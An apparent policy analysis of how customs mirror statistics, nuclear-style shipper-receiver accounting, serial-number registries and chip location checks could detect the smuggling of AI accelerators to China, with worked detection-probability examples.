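One group of smugglers may use several routes at once. Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 over servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China: 50 through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 never left Taiwan. Depending on how the shipments were declared, they could have affected the mirror gaps between half a dozen pairs of trading partners, each by a few million dollars.

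A gap can still appear at the Chinese end, because the controls are American and importers in China may have no reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs. This could change, because China has restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, since the United States lifted its ban in July 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Honest trade also produces most of the gaps in the table. *Pattern Recognition of Aluminium Arbitrage in Global Trade Data* (2025) compares countries' records of the aluminium trade from 2020 to 2024. It uses the label "phantom exports" for exports that no importer recorded, and "smuggling inflows" for imports that no exporter recorded. By that definition, at least $139 billion of Hong Kong's chip exports to China in 2023 would be phantom exports, though nearly all of them were probably ordinary re-exports.

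### Adapting the safeguards test

Safeguards staff expect a shipper-receiver difference near zero and compare it with its limit of error. A mirror gap is rarely near zero, so an analyst has to subtract its usual level first:

Standardised gap = (this year's gap − usual gap) ÷ standard deviation of the yearly gap

Suppose the analyst accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and looks only in the direction in which smuggling would push the gap. The alarm then goes off when the standardised gap exceeds 1.645. With D for the value of the diverted goods, σ for the standard deviation and Z for a standard normal variable:

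Chance of detection = P(Z > 1.645 − D/σ)

The hardest number to choose is σ, which the examples below set at 10% of the trade on the route. That is consistent with the gaps Hammer, Jones and Wang found after adjusting for Hong Kong. Over the five years shown earlier, the standard deviation of the gap was about 12 percentage points for American electrical machinery going to China and Hong Kong. In the other direction, it was about 4 points for electrical machinery and 9 for other machinery. Those figures are old and cover far more than chips, so 10% is only a reasonable guess.

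Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took about 280,000 AI chips to China in 2025. At the Supermicro servers' price of about $31,250 per chip, those chips would be worth $8.75 billion. China imported $350 billion of integrated circuits in 2023, according to TrendEconomy. If the test covers all chip imports into China, with 10% noise, σ is $35 billion, and smuggling on this scale would move the gap by only a quarter of a standard deviation. The test would have about an 8% chance of detecting it.

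Using a more recent import total lowers the chance of detection only slightly, to 7.5%. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* reports that the country imported 3,035.5 billion yuan of chips in 2025, or about $425 billion. Epoch AI's estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% range of 110,000 to 751,000 chips, but the chance of detection across that range is still only 6% to 14%.

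These figures are the best case for the test, in which every smuggled chip adds to the gap and customs count it as an integrated circuit. If the chips arrive inside servers, they fall under the codes for computers, and the gap for integrated circuits doesn't change. The test would then raise an alarm only by chance, 5% of the time.

Epoch AI values Megaspeed's missing GPUs at about $1.7 billion. Suppose someone diverted the same amount on a single route the size of Singapore's chip exports to China, which were $19 billion in 2023. With 10% noise, σ is $1.9 billion, and the test has about a 23% chance of detecting the diversion if it leaves a gap. The route is only an illustration, because Megaspeed imported its GPUs into Malaysia and Indonesia.

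The result depends heavily on the noise:

| Noise, as a share of trade | $8.75bn in China's $425bn of chip imports | $1.7bn on a $19bn route |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66% | Over 99% |
| 3% | 17% | 91% |
| 5% | 11% | 56% |
| 10% | 8% | 23% |
| 20% | 6% | 12% |

To detect a diversion 95% of the time, D has to be at least 3.29 times σ. The noise could therefore be at most 2.7% of the trade on the single route, and 0.6% for China as a whole. Noise that low seems unrealistic for figures that depend on thousands of traders. If freight and insurance make up 1.5% of the value of imported chips, a 40% rise in shipping rates would move the national gap by 0.6% of the trade.

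### A large gap between Malaysia and China

The test works much better when the diverted goods are a large share of the recorded trade. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that in 2024 and 2025 China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

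The mirror gap is −$3.2 billion, or 84% of China's figure. If the usual gap were zero, the test would raise an alarm unless the noise exceeded 51% of the trade. Diversion could also plausibly explain a gap of this size. At $31,250 per chip, the gap would represent about 100,000 chips, compared with the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China over the two years. If Chinese importers declared resale prices, which can be one and a half to two times as high, it would represent about 50,000 to 70,000 chips.

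The pattern fits servers that leave Malaysia without papers but have papers when they enter China. This is probably the best public evidence that a mirror gap can reveal chip smuggling, although Juniewicz says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling.

Honest trade could produce the same gap. Malaysian servers might reach China through a trader in Singapore, Malaysia and China might classify the same equipment under different codes, or Malaysia might leave goods that only passed through a free zone out of its statistics.

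An analyst could test these explanations. If Singapore were the reason for the gap, Malaysia's recorded server exports to Singapore should be several billion dollars higher than Singapore's recorded imports from Malaysia. If different codes were the reason, adding computer parts to both sides' figures should close the gap. The analyst could also check how large the gap was before the United States restricted chip sales to China, since a gap that was already 84% in 2021 would be weak evidence about AI chips.

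### How many false alarms to expect

Smugglers can change routes, so an agency would want to test many of them. If it tests 200 routes every month and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate, it can expect:

200 × 12 × 0.05 = 120 false alarms a year

If two of the routes carried diversions as large, relative to their trade, as the $1.7 billion in the single-route example, they would add about five genuine alarms a year with 10% noise. About 4% of all alarms would then be genuine, and the staff could not tell which ones from the gaps alone.

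A stricter threshold reduces the number of false alarms but also misses more smuggling:

| False-alarm rate per test | False alarms a year | Detection with 10% noise | Detection with 3% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 23% | 91% |
| 1% | 24 | 8% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 2.4 | 1% | 46% |

With 3% noise, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be quite useful, because the agency could investigate two or three false alarms a year and still have a nearly even chance of detecting the diversion in any given month. With 10% noise, no threshold works well.

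The real number of false alarms would probably be higher than 120, because the calculation assumes that the agency knows the usual gap and σ exactly. In practice, it would have to estimate both from past data. If it compared each month with the same month in the previous five years, it would base each estimate on only five figures. Some estimates of σ would be much too low by chance, and the supposed 5% test would raise a false alarm about 10% of the time, or roughly 250 times a year.

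Each alarm would also take longer to resolve than a shipper-receiver difference. Staff at the fuel factory can reweigh a cylinder the same afternoon, but an agency investigating a mirror gap would have to ask two foreign customs services for confidential declarations, weeks after the goods had left the port.

### Why customs noise is different from weighing error

A plant can measure its scale's error with certified weights before any uranium arrives, as Coleman explains, but trade statistics have no equivalent. Nobody knows the true value of the computers that went from Taiwan to Malaysia last year, so an analyst can't work out how much of the gap was error. Customs officers could open a random sample of declared shipments and count the mistakes, but they would learn nothing about undeclared shipments.

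The analyst has to estimate the noise from past gaps, which may already include smuggling. Suppose the same $1.7 billion diversion on the $19 billion route had also taken place in the last two of the five baseline years. The earlier smuggling would raise both the usual gap and its standard deviation, and the chance of detecting this year's diversion would fall from 23% to about 10%. If the diversion had been constant in all five years, it would be part of the usual gap.

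Recording noise also changes from one period to the next. A new free zone, a change of commodity code or one large trader moving its sales office from Hong Kong to Singapore can shift a gap permanently. A scale can drift too, but staff will notice when they next check it against the certified weight.

The most important difference is that smugglers write some of the records themselves. They can choose the description, declared value and destination of the servers, and whether to declare them at all, whereas a thief who takes uranium from a cylinder doesn't normally control the receiver's scale reading.

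Smugglers who knew about the test could also spread their shipments. If they divided the $1.7 billion equally among five routes of $19 billion each, the chance of an alarm on each route would be 7%. The chance of at least one alarm across all five would be 31%, but it would be 23% even without smuggling.

Nuclear plants have this problem too. A dishonest operator can falsify measurements or keep poor instruments so that the limit of error stays wide. But inspectors can take their own samples. American rules also limit how imprecise a plant's overall measurements may be, while no trade agreement limits the size of a mirror gap.

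### Would narrower product codes help?

The strongest argument for the test is that it is weak mostly because trade codes group accelerators with too many other goods. Suppose AI servers had their own code and made up only $3 billion of the $19 billion route. If the noise stayed at 10%, a diversion of $1.7 billion would almost certainly raise an alarm.

But the noise would probably rise, because traders and customs services disagree more about narrow categories. The chance of detection would be 60% with 30% noise and 30% with 50% noise. Both are higher than the 23% for the whole route, so narrower codes look worthwhile unless they are very unreliable.

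Even detailed customs codes are currently too broad. In March 2026, U.S. Customs and Border Protection classified a GB300 rack with 72 GPUs under the ten-digit code 8471.50.0150. Megaspeed recorded a price of $3.2 million for what was probably one of these racks. In July, the agency's *The tariff classification of a motherboard from China* (2026) put a motherboard for a small desktop computer under the same code. Public data can be even broader. The Taiwanese export figures that TrendForce used stop at four digits, so they combine budget notebooks and Nvidia's most expensive servers in one total.

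The United States has already shown that importers can sort chips by performance. Its January 2026 tariff applies to chips within certain ranges of processing performance and memory bandwidth. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* notes that these ranges draw on export control rules. Goods in the same product codes that fall outside the ranges have a separate heading, 9903.79.02, so an importer has to know whether a server falls within them.

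National codes can also appear quickly. According to the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the president signed the tariff on 14 January and it took effect the next day. But a mirror comparison needs the exporter and importer to use the same category, and the World Customs Organization's *HS Nomenclature 2028 Edition* took six years of technical discussions.

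Narrow codes also lead to disputes about what belongs in them. In *Atlas Power LLC v. United States*, Wang (2026), a judge at the US Court of International Trade, had to classify an Nvidia board for mining cryptocurrency. The company had declared the boards, imported in late 2021, as computer parts, and customs had accepted this. When the company sued over the duty, government lawyers argued that the boards belonged under a code for other electrical machines. The judge sided with the company on the code, more than four years after the boards arrived. Since an honest declaration can divide officials within one government, different governments will sometimes disagree about how to classify an AI accelerator.

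With a dedicated code, smugglers would also know which code to avoid. In the 1990s, Chinese importers mislabelled goods as types taxed at lower rates, and someone smuggling AI servers has a stronger reason to mislabel them. If only the exporter or only the importer did this, it could still help the test, because it would create gaps of opposite sign in two neighbouring codes.

### Numbers, weights and prices

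Counting chips in the broad categories would not reveal 280,000 AI chips, because China imported 591.7 billion integrated circuits in 2025, about two million for every AI chip. Their value would be easier to detect, because an AI chip costs more than 40,000 times as much as the average imported chip, which costs about 72 cents. If the import total included all 280,000, they would make up about 2% of its value. But the average price rose by 2.7% in yuan that year, and ordinary changes in memory prices or in the mix of chips could explain that rise.

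An average price can reveal more in a smaller category. Suppose a country imports 1,000 tonnes of computer parts at $100 per kilogram, and a trader adds 10 tonnes of AI hardware worth $2,000 per kilogram. The added hardware raises the total weight by 1% and the average price by 19%.

*Pattern Recognition of Ozone-Depleting Substance Exports in Global Trade Data* (2025) applies this idea to chemicals that damage the ozone layer. For each product code, it finds the range that contains the middle half of prices per kilogram and flags trades far outside it. After removing trades of negligible weight, it had 1,288 anomalies from three years of data for customs officers to review. The method doesn't need a second country's records, so it can work where the mirror gap is zero. But an unusual price isn't proof of a crime, and a smuggler who invents a description can also invent a price to match.

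Customs services also have more sophisticated tools. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (2025) describes two linked systems in the European Union. WebARIADNE searches individual declarations and published totals for statistical anomalies, and THESEUS sends the results to customs officers. One of WebARIADNE's tests uses Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many large, varied sets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% begin with a 9. Made-up numbers tend not to follow this pattern.

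Benford's law is less promising for AI servers, because genuine prices are similar. Megaspeed recorded 249 modules at $3.2 million each, so if its agent declared them separately, every value would begin with a 3. Comparing prices with those of similar servers seems more useful.

### Sudden changes and other evidence

An analyst can also check whether mirror gaps change after a new rule, as economists did with sanctions on Russia. The American licence requirement of 19 November 2026 for Malaysia and four other countries suits this test because it covers advanced chips but not ordinary computers. If smugglers respond by naming other destinations, gaps for servers should grow on routes to those destinations, while gaps for laptops should stay about the same.

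Comparing many months reduces the noise. If the monthly gap on the $19 billion route has a standard deviation of 10% of trade, and the months are independent, then the change in the average gap between the 24 months before a rule and the 12 months after it has a standard deviation of 3.5% of trade. The comparison would have an 81% chance of detecting a new diversion of $1.7 billion a year.

However, independence is a strong assumption. If recording practices also shift between the two periods, with a standard deviation of 5% of trade, the chance falls to 43%. Averaging more months won't remove the noise from that shift, just as weighing a cylinder again doesn't correct a badly calibrated scale. The rule may also change honest trade, since companies might rush orders through before it takes effect and then wait for licences. Their shipments would affect gaps for servers but not for laptops.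 December 2026 is the first full month under the new rule, so the data can't show much yet.

Even a weak test can be useful alongside other evidence. With a 23% chance of detection and a 5% false-alarm rate, an alarm is about 4.5 times as likely on a route with a diversion as on one without. If 1% of routes carry a diversion, an alarm raises the probability for that route to about 4%. If investigators then find a second sign that is unrelated to the customs data and ten times as common on routes with a diversion as on those without, the probability rises to about 31%, which would be enough to justify a visit.

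According to 정, American officials who visited a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in late 2024 found advanced chips still in their boxes instead of installed in servers, and took this as a sign that someone might send the chips to China. The officials could not have learned from a mirror gap that the chips were still in boxes, but a gap might help officials with few inspectors decide which country to visit first.

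## What would a safeguards-quality comparison for chips require?

A safeguards-quality comparison would track individual accelerators by serial number, and buyers would have to confirm each one by checking the hardware itself. In the example below, a seller ships 10,000 accelerators and the buyer confirms 9,940. A few questions narrow the difference of 60 accelerators to two missing servers. No country seems to run such a system yet, though the US Congress is close to requiring parts of one.

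### What customs statistics lack

A shipper-receiver difference is informative because it meets six requirements, most of which customs statistics don't:

| Requirement | Shipper-receiver difference | Customs statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Same unit | Both plants report kilograms of uranium | Both countries report dollars, but often only the importer includes freight |
| Same batch | Both reports concern one identified cylinder | Published totals combine many consignments |
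| Two independent observations | The receiver weighs and analyses what arrived | The importer usually copies the seller's invoice |
| Known error | About 0.3% for four cylinders | Nobody has measured it |
| Deadline | Each plant has to report within a fixed time | Totals appear regularly, but nobody has to match them |
| Duty to explain | The plant must resolve a large difference | Neither country owes the other an explanation |

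Meeting one more requirement, such as a dedicated product code for AI servers, wouldn't be enough. The code would make the two totals more comparable, but the importer would still copy its figures from the invoice.

Chips are easier to account for than uranium in one respect, because they are counted rather than weighed. A scale error can make a uranium cylinder appear 1.5 kg short, but the limit of error for a count of accelerators is zero, apart from clerical mistakes. Even one missing serial number is therefore worth asking about. The closest nuclear equivalent is the sealed fuel at a power reactor.

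### Matching 10,000 accelerators

BIS could run the registry, since it already licenses these exports. The procedure might be:

1. On the day of shipment, the seller reports each accelerator's serial number, the number of the server that contains it, the buyer and the delivery address.
2. Within 10 days of delivery, the buyer reads the serial numbers from the hardware and reports them.
3. Software pairs the two reports.
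4. BIS asks both companies about any number that appears in only one report.
5. If the answers don't settle the matter, inspectors visit.

Pairing reports by serial number should work much better than transit matching, in which software could match only a quarter of foreign transfers, partly because plants rename batches. An accelerator keeps its serial number when a manufacturer mounts it in a server or a buyer splits a delivery between two sites. But it may be transferred several times between the chip designer and the data centre, and each transfer needs its own pair of reports.

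Suppose the 10,000 accelerators are in 1,250 servers and cost $31,250 each, or $312.5 million in total. By the deadline, the buyer has reported 9,960 numbers. Of these, 9,940 match the seller's list and 20 match nothing, which leaves 60 of the seller's numbers open:

| Explanation | Accelerators | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 20 | Each of the buyer's 20 stray numbers differs from an open number by one character |
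| Late reports | 16 | Two servers were still at the airport, and the buyer confirms them a week later |
| Returns | 8 | One server arrived damaged, and the seller confirms that it came back |
| Unexplained | 16 | The seller has a delivery note for two servers, but the buyer can't find them |

BIS shouldn't correct typing errors in serial numbers itself, because a thief could take 20 accelerators, report 20 almost correct numbers and rely on BIS to fix them. The buyer should read the serial numbers on those 20 accelerators again, preferably with a scanner.

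The two missing servers are worth $500,000, or 0.16% of the shipment. If this shipment were the only trade on the route and the mirror gap had noise equal to 10% of trade value, the noise would be about 60 times the loss. With a registry, BIS would know the 16 serial numbers, the last company that acknowledged having the hardware, and the date. If one of the serial numbers later appeared in a warranty claim or a Chinese loan filing, investigators could work backwards from that record.

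Scaling up looks manageable. At the same rates, a million accelerators would leave 6,000 open numbers, and 1,600 of them would still be unexplained after the first questions. Because accelerators are shipped in servers, those 1,600 might be only about 200 cases.

### Why a copied list proves nothing

Suppose 500 of the accelerators go to China and the buyer uploads the seller's packing list as its confirmation. All 10,000 numbers would match, just as they would if everything had arrived, so the match doesn't show whether any are missing.

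BIS could keep the seller's report confidential and ask the buyer to supply the numbers on its own. This would stop a lazy buyer from copying the report, but the buyer might still find the same numbers on the boxes and invoices, and a dishonest seller could send the buyer the list.

A better method is to test the accelerator itself. The registry sends it a random number, which the accelerator signs with a secret key stored in the chip. Someone who has only the packing list cannot produce that signature. Nvidia already offers a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that cryptographically checks the integrity of GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

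A correct signature shows that the real chip is switched on somewhere, unless someone has extracted the key. The response time gives some idea of where. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that responds within one millisecond is at most 100 km from the computer that sent the request. The owner can delay a response but can't make it travel faster than light. A fast response to a computer in Kuala Lumpur is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one could come from China or from a congested network in Malaysia.

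Location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Kuala Lumpur from Shanghai, but it isn't enough to distinguish neighboring warehouses, and it can't always distinguish southern Malaysia from Singapore.

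### What inspectors would have to check

Counting 1,250 servers in a data centre doesn't show that they are the right ones, as the alleged use of stand-in equipment in the Supermicro case suggests. Serial numbers on stickers don't solve this, because anyone with a printer can put one machine's number on another. Inspectors would need to read the number electronically and watch the chip sign a fresh challenge.

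They wouldn't have to check every accelerator. The sampling formula in Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the number of random checks needed for one inspection:

Checks = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − M/N)

Here p is the desired chance of finding at least one missing chip, M is the number missing and N is the number declared. For 10,000 declared accelerators and a 95% chance:

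| Accelerators missing | Random checks |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 500 | 59 |
| 100 | 299 |
| 16 | 1,871 |

A short visit would therefore very likely expose the buyer who copied the list to hide 500 missing accelerators. Looking for the two lost servers this way would take far too long, but in that case the honest confirmations already show which numbers are missing.

The inspector has to choose the serial numbers, and the operator must not know them in advance. An operator could still claim that the accelerators an inspector asks for were shipped the day before. Baker suggests requiring sites to hold chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that inspectors have time to ask for them. Two sites might also show inspectors the same servers on different days. Same-day visits or seals would prevent this.

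Inspectors should look for surplus accelerators as well as missing ones. If a site has 500 unreported accelerators, they may be the ones missing from another site. To find such a surplus, Baker proposes counting the chips in server rooms, reading the identifiers of some of them and watching the exits during the visit.

### Proposals for chip accounts

Baker's registry is part of a hypothetical treaty on AI development. Countries would declare the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory, along with the machines that make such chips. They would keep data-centre chips in declared factories, data centres, storage sites or disposal facilities, except for limited periods in transit.

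Most of the verification methods Baker describes have a nuclear precedent. Inspectors would monitor production at chip factories, watch the gates for undeclared shipments, check random samples of chips and witness the destruction of old ones. Intelligence agencies would use satellites to look for secret sites. Baker counts at least five layers of defence against large-scale use of chips at undeclared locations, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. He presents it as a demonstration that known methods could work, not as a policy recommendation.

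That reliability depends on access. Most of the layers need the consent of the country where the chips are, and an American registry wouldn't have China's consent. The registry might show that 500 accelerators had left a data centre in Malaysia, but inspectors couldn't look for them in Shanghai.

Nuclear safeguards have the same limitation. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a declared facility under comprehensive safeguards, but those safeguards repeatedly failed to reveal undeclared facilities. The IAEA investigated such facilities in four states, and in three it learned of the sites mainly or entirely through intelligence tips. Good accounts of chips might likewise push smugglers towards suppliers and sites that never join the registry.

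In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stricter accounts for a different purpose, which is to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans. A coalition led by the United States and China would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If the accelerators in the earlier example were H100s, the two missing servers would be just within the limit, but a single rack with 72 newer chips would far exceed it.

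Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. Export controls need much less, because BIS only has to know where a chip is and who has it. It doesn't have to verify what the chip is computing, which is harder and more sensitive.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, a 2024 survey by Akash Wasil and co-authors, groups ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Customs data analysis, satellite imagery and energy monitoring need little or none. Inspections of data centres need the host country's permission, and location tracking needs rules about the hardware. Customs data may therefore remain useful for monitoring countries that refuse to cooperate in other ways, although it is much weaker evidence than an inspection.

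### Laws and location checks in December 2026

The US Chip Security Act is not yet law but has become much more likely to pass. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

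As Faisal describes the act, the Commerce Department would have to set rules for tracking exported AI chips by monitoring either their location or companies' inventories. The draft allows facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). These options differ greatly in value, so how much the act achieves would depend on which one the department chose. A company's statement that its chips are where they should be is no better than a copied packing list unless someone checks it.

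The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company, a member of the association, could implement them. Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond when asked to confirm it.

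In July 2025 Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country needs a permit, and that companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. The rule covers goods in transit, which trade statistics leave out. But it records only the chips whose owners apply, and whoever sent the 72 servers through Kuala Lumpur airport had described them as computer components.

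Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. It has given no start date. The tool uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia also says it will continue to visit customers' sites after delivery.

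More than 100,000 data-centre GPUs currently use the tool, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone appears to have imported. A smuggler can also leave the software off or unplug the server. A chip's failure to report is informative only if someone knows that it should be reporting, so the tool needs a complete list of what Nvidia and its partners sold, and to whom. Nvidia apparently lacked such a list for Megaspeed, which is a good reason to have sellers and buyers report directly to a government instead of relying on the manufacturer's records.

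### Objections

Companies may object that a registry would reveal their customers, purchases and data-centre locations to competitors or spies. Baker replies that governments have accepted similar disclosures. Nearly all states told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the United States and the Soviet Union shared the locations of nuclear weapon bases. Companies could also scramble each serial number with a shared secret key, so that software could match the reports without storing the real numbers. But the authority would still see how many chips each company handled, and inspectors would need the real addresses.

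Cost seems a weaker objection to the records than to the inspections. Manufacturers already keep serial numbers for warranties, so reporting them should add little cost. In a deliberately pessimistic estimate for a worldwide treaty, Baker found that inspections would interrupt data centres at a cost of about 0.006% of gross world product, compared with 0.002% for nuclear inspections, even if AI chips produced all of the world's output. Baker also noted that the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year, while estimates of the number of large data centres ranged from 100 to 1,000. Companies have built many more data centres since then.

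Delay may matter more to sellers. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that the November licensing rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks. He also said the company would gladly promise to use Fleet Intelligence if this helped its customers get approval. Sellers might support a registry if buyers with a good record of confirmations got their licences faster.

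Resale is a more serious problem, because a perfect match on delivery doesn't show where the chips are a year later. Nuclear accounts treat every later transfer as a new shipment. Under the same rule, a Malaysian data centre that sold 800 accelerators would become the shipper and remain responsible for them until the next owner confirmed receipt. American law already covers some transactions after the first sale. Morrison Foerster notes that the November controls on remote access also apply to later re-exports and transfers within a country, whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. But a shell company can sell its servers and dissolve before anyone checks, so BIS would still need random inspections and perhaps a deposit from new buyers.

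Some governments won't report at all. China is unlikely to help enforce rules it opposes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes its objections to the three export-control measures in July. A registry could work even if many governments didn't take part, because the United States can make the buyer's confirmation a condition of an export licence. It can also put pressure on the countries that chips pass through. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it may impose import restrictions or new licence requirements on states that tolerate evasion of the November rule, or lower their status under American export controls. This pressure works only while buyers can't get comparable chips elsewhere, and inspectors still need permission to enter a foreign data centre.

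The registry would also be missing many chips at the start, because companies have already sold millions of accelerators without it. The United States has had the same problem with the highly enriched uranium it exported. Owners could declare the chips they hold as of a starting date, and Nvidia could withhold repairs and software updates from undeclared chips, but smugglers' customers wouldn't come forward. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records, mandatory declarations, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence to find the undeclared chips. The missing chips would also matter less over time, because today's accelerators will be obsolete long before the uranium stops being useful.

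### What customs data could still do

A registry contains only what companies report. If a seller leaves out a shipment, there is no open serial number for the software to query. Customs data could reveal some of these omissions because exporters file declarations for other reasons, whether or not the seller has joined the registry.

Suppose the registry lists $900 million of AI servers shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia in a quarter, but Malaysia records only $700 million of computers and computer parts from Taiwan. After allowing for goods in transit, at least some of the missing $200 million must have entered under another code or partner country, or without a declaration. The breadth of the product codes strengthens this finding, because the $700 million should include laptops too.

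The opposite result would be much harder to interpret. If Malaysia recorded $1.2 billion, the extra $300 million could be ordinary computers or unreported accelerators. A narrow product code would help, even one too unreliable for a mirror comparison, because the analyst would be comparing one country's customs total with a list of known chips rather than with another country's total.

Customs officers could do better by checking individual declarations. If every export declaration for an AI server had to include the registry's number for the shipment, officers could hold any server that arrived at the port without that number. They would still have to open some boxes labelled as ordinary computer parts to look for mislabelled servers.

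The registry could help explain mirror gaps, such as the $3.2 billion gap in server trade between Malaysia and China. BIS could check how many accelerators Malaysian buyers had confirmed in the same period and ask to see a random sample. If the accelerators were still in their racks, the gap would probably have another cause.
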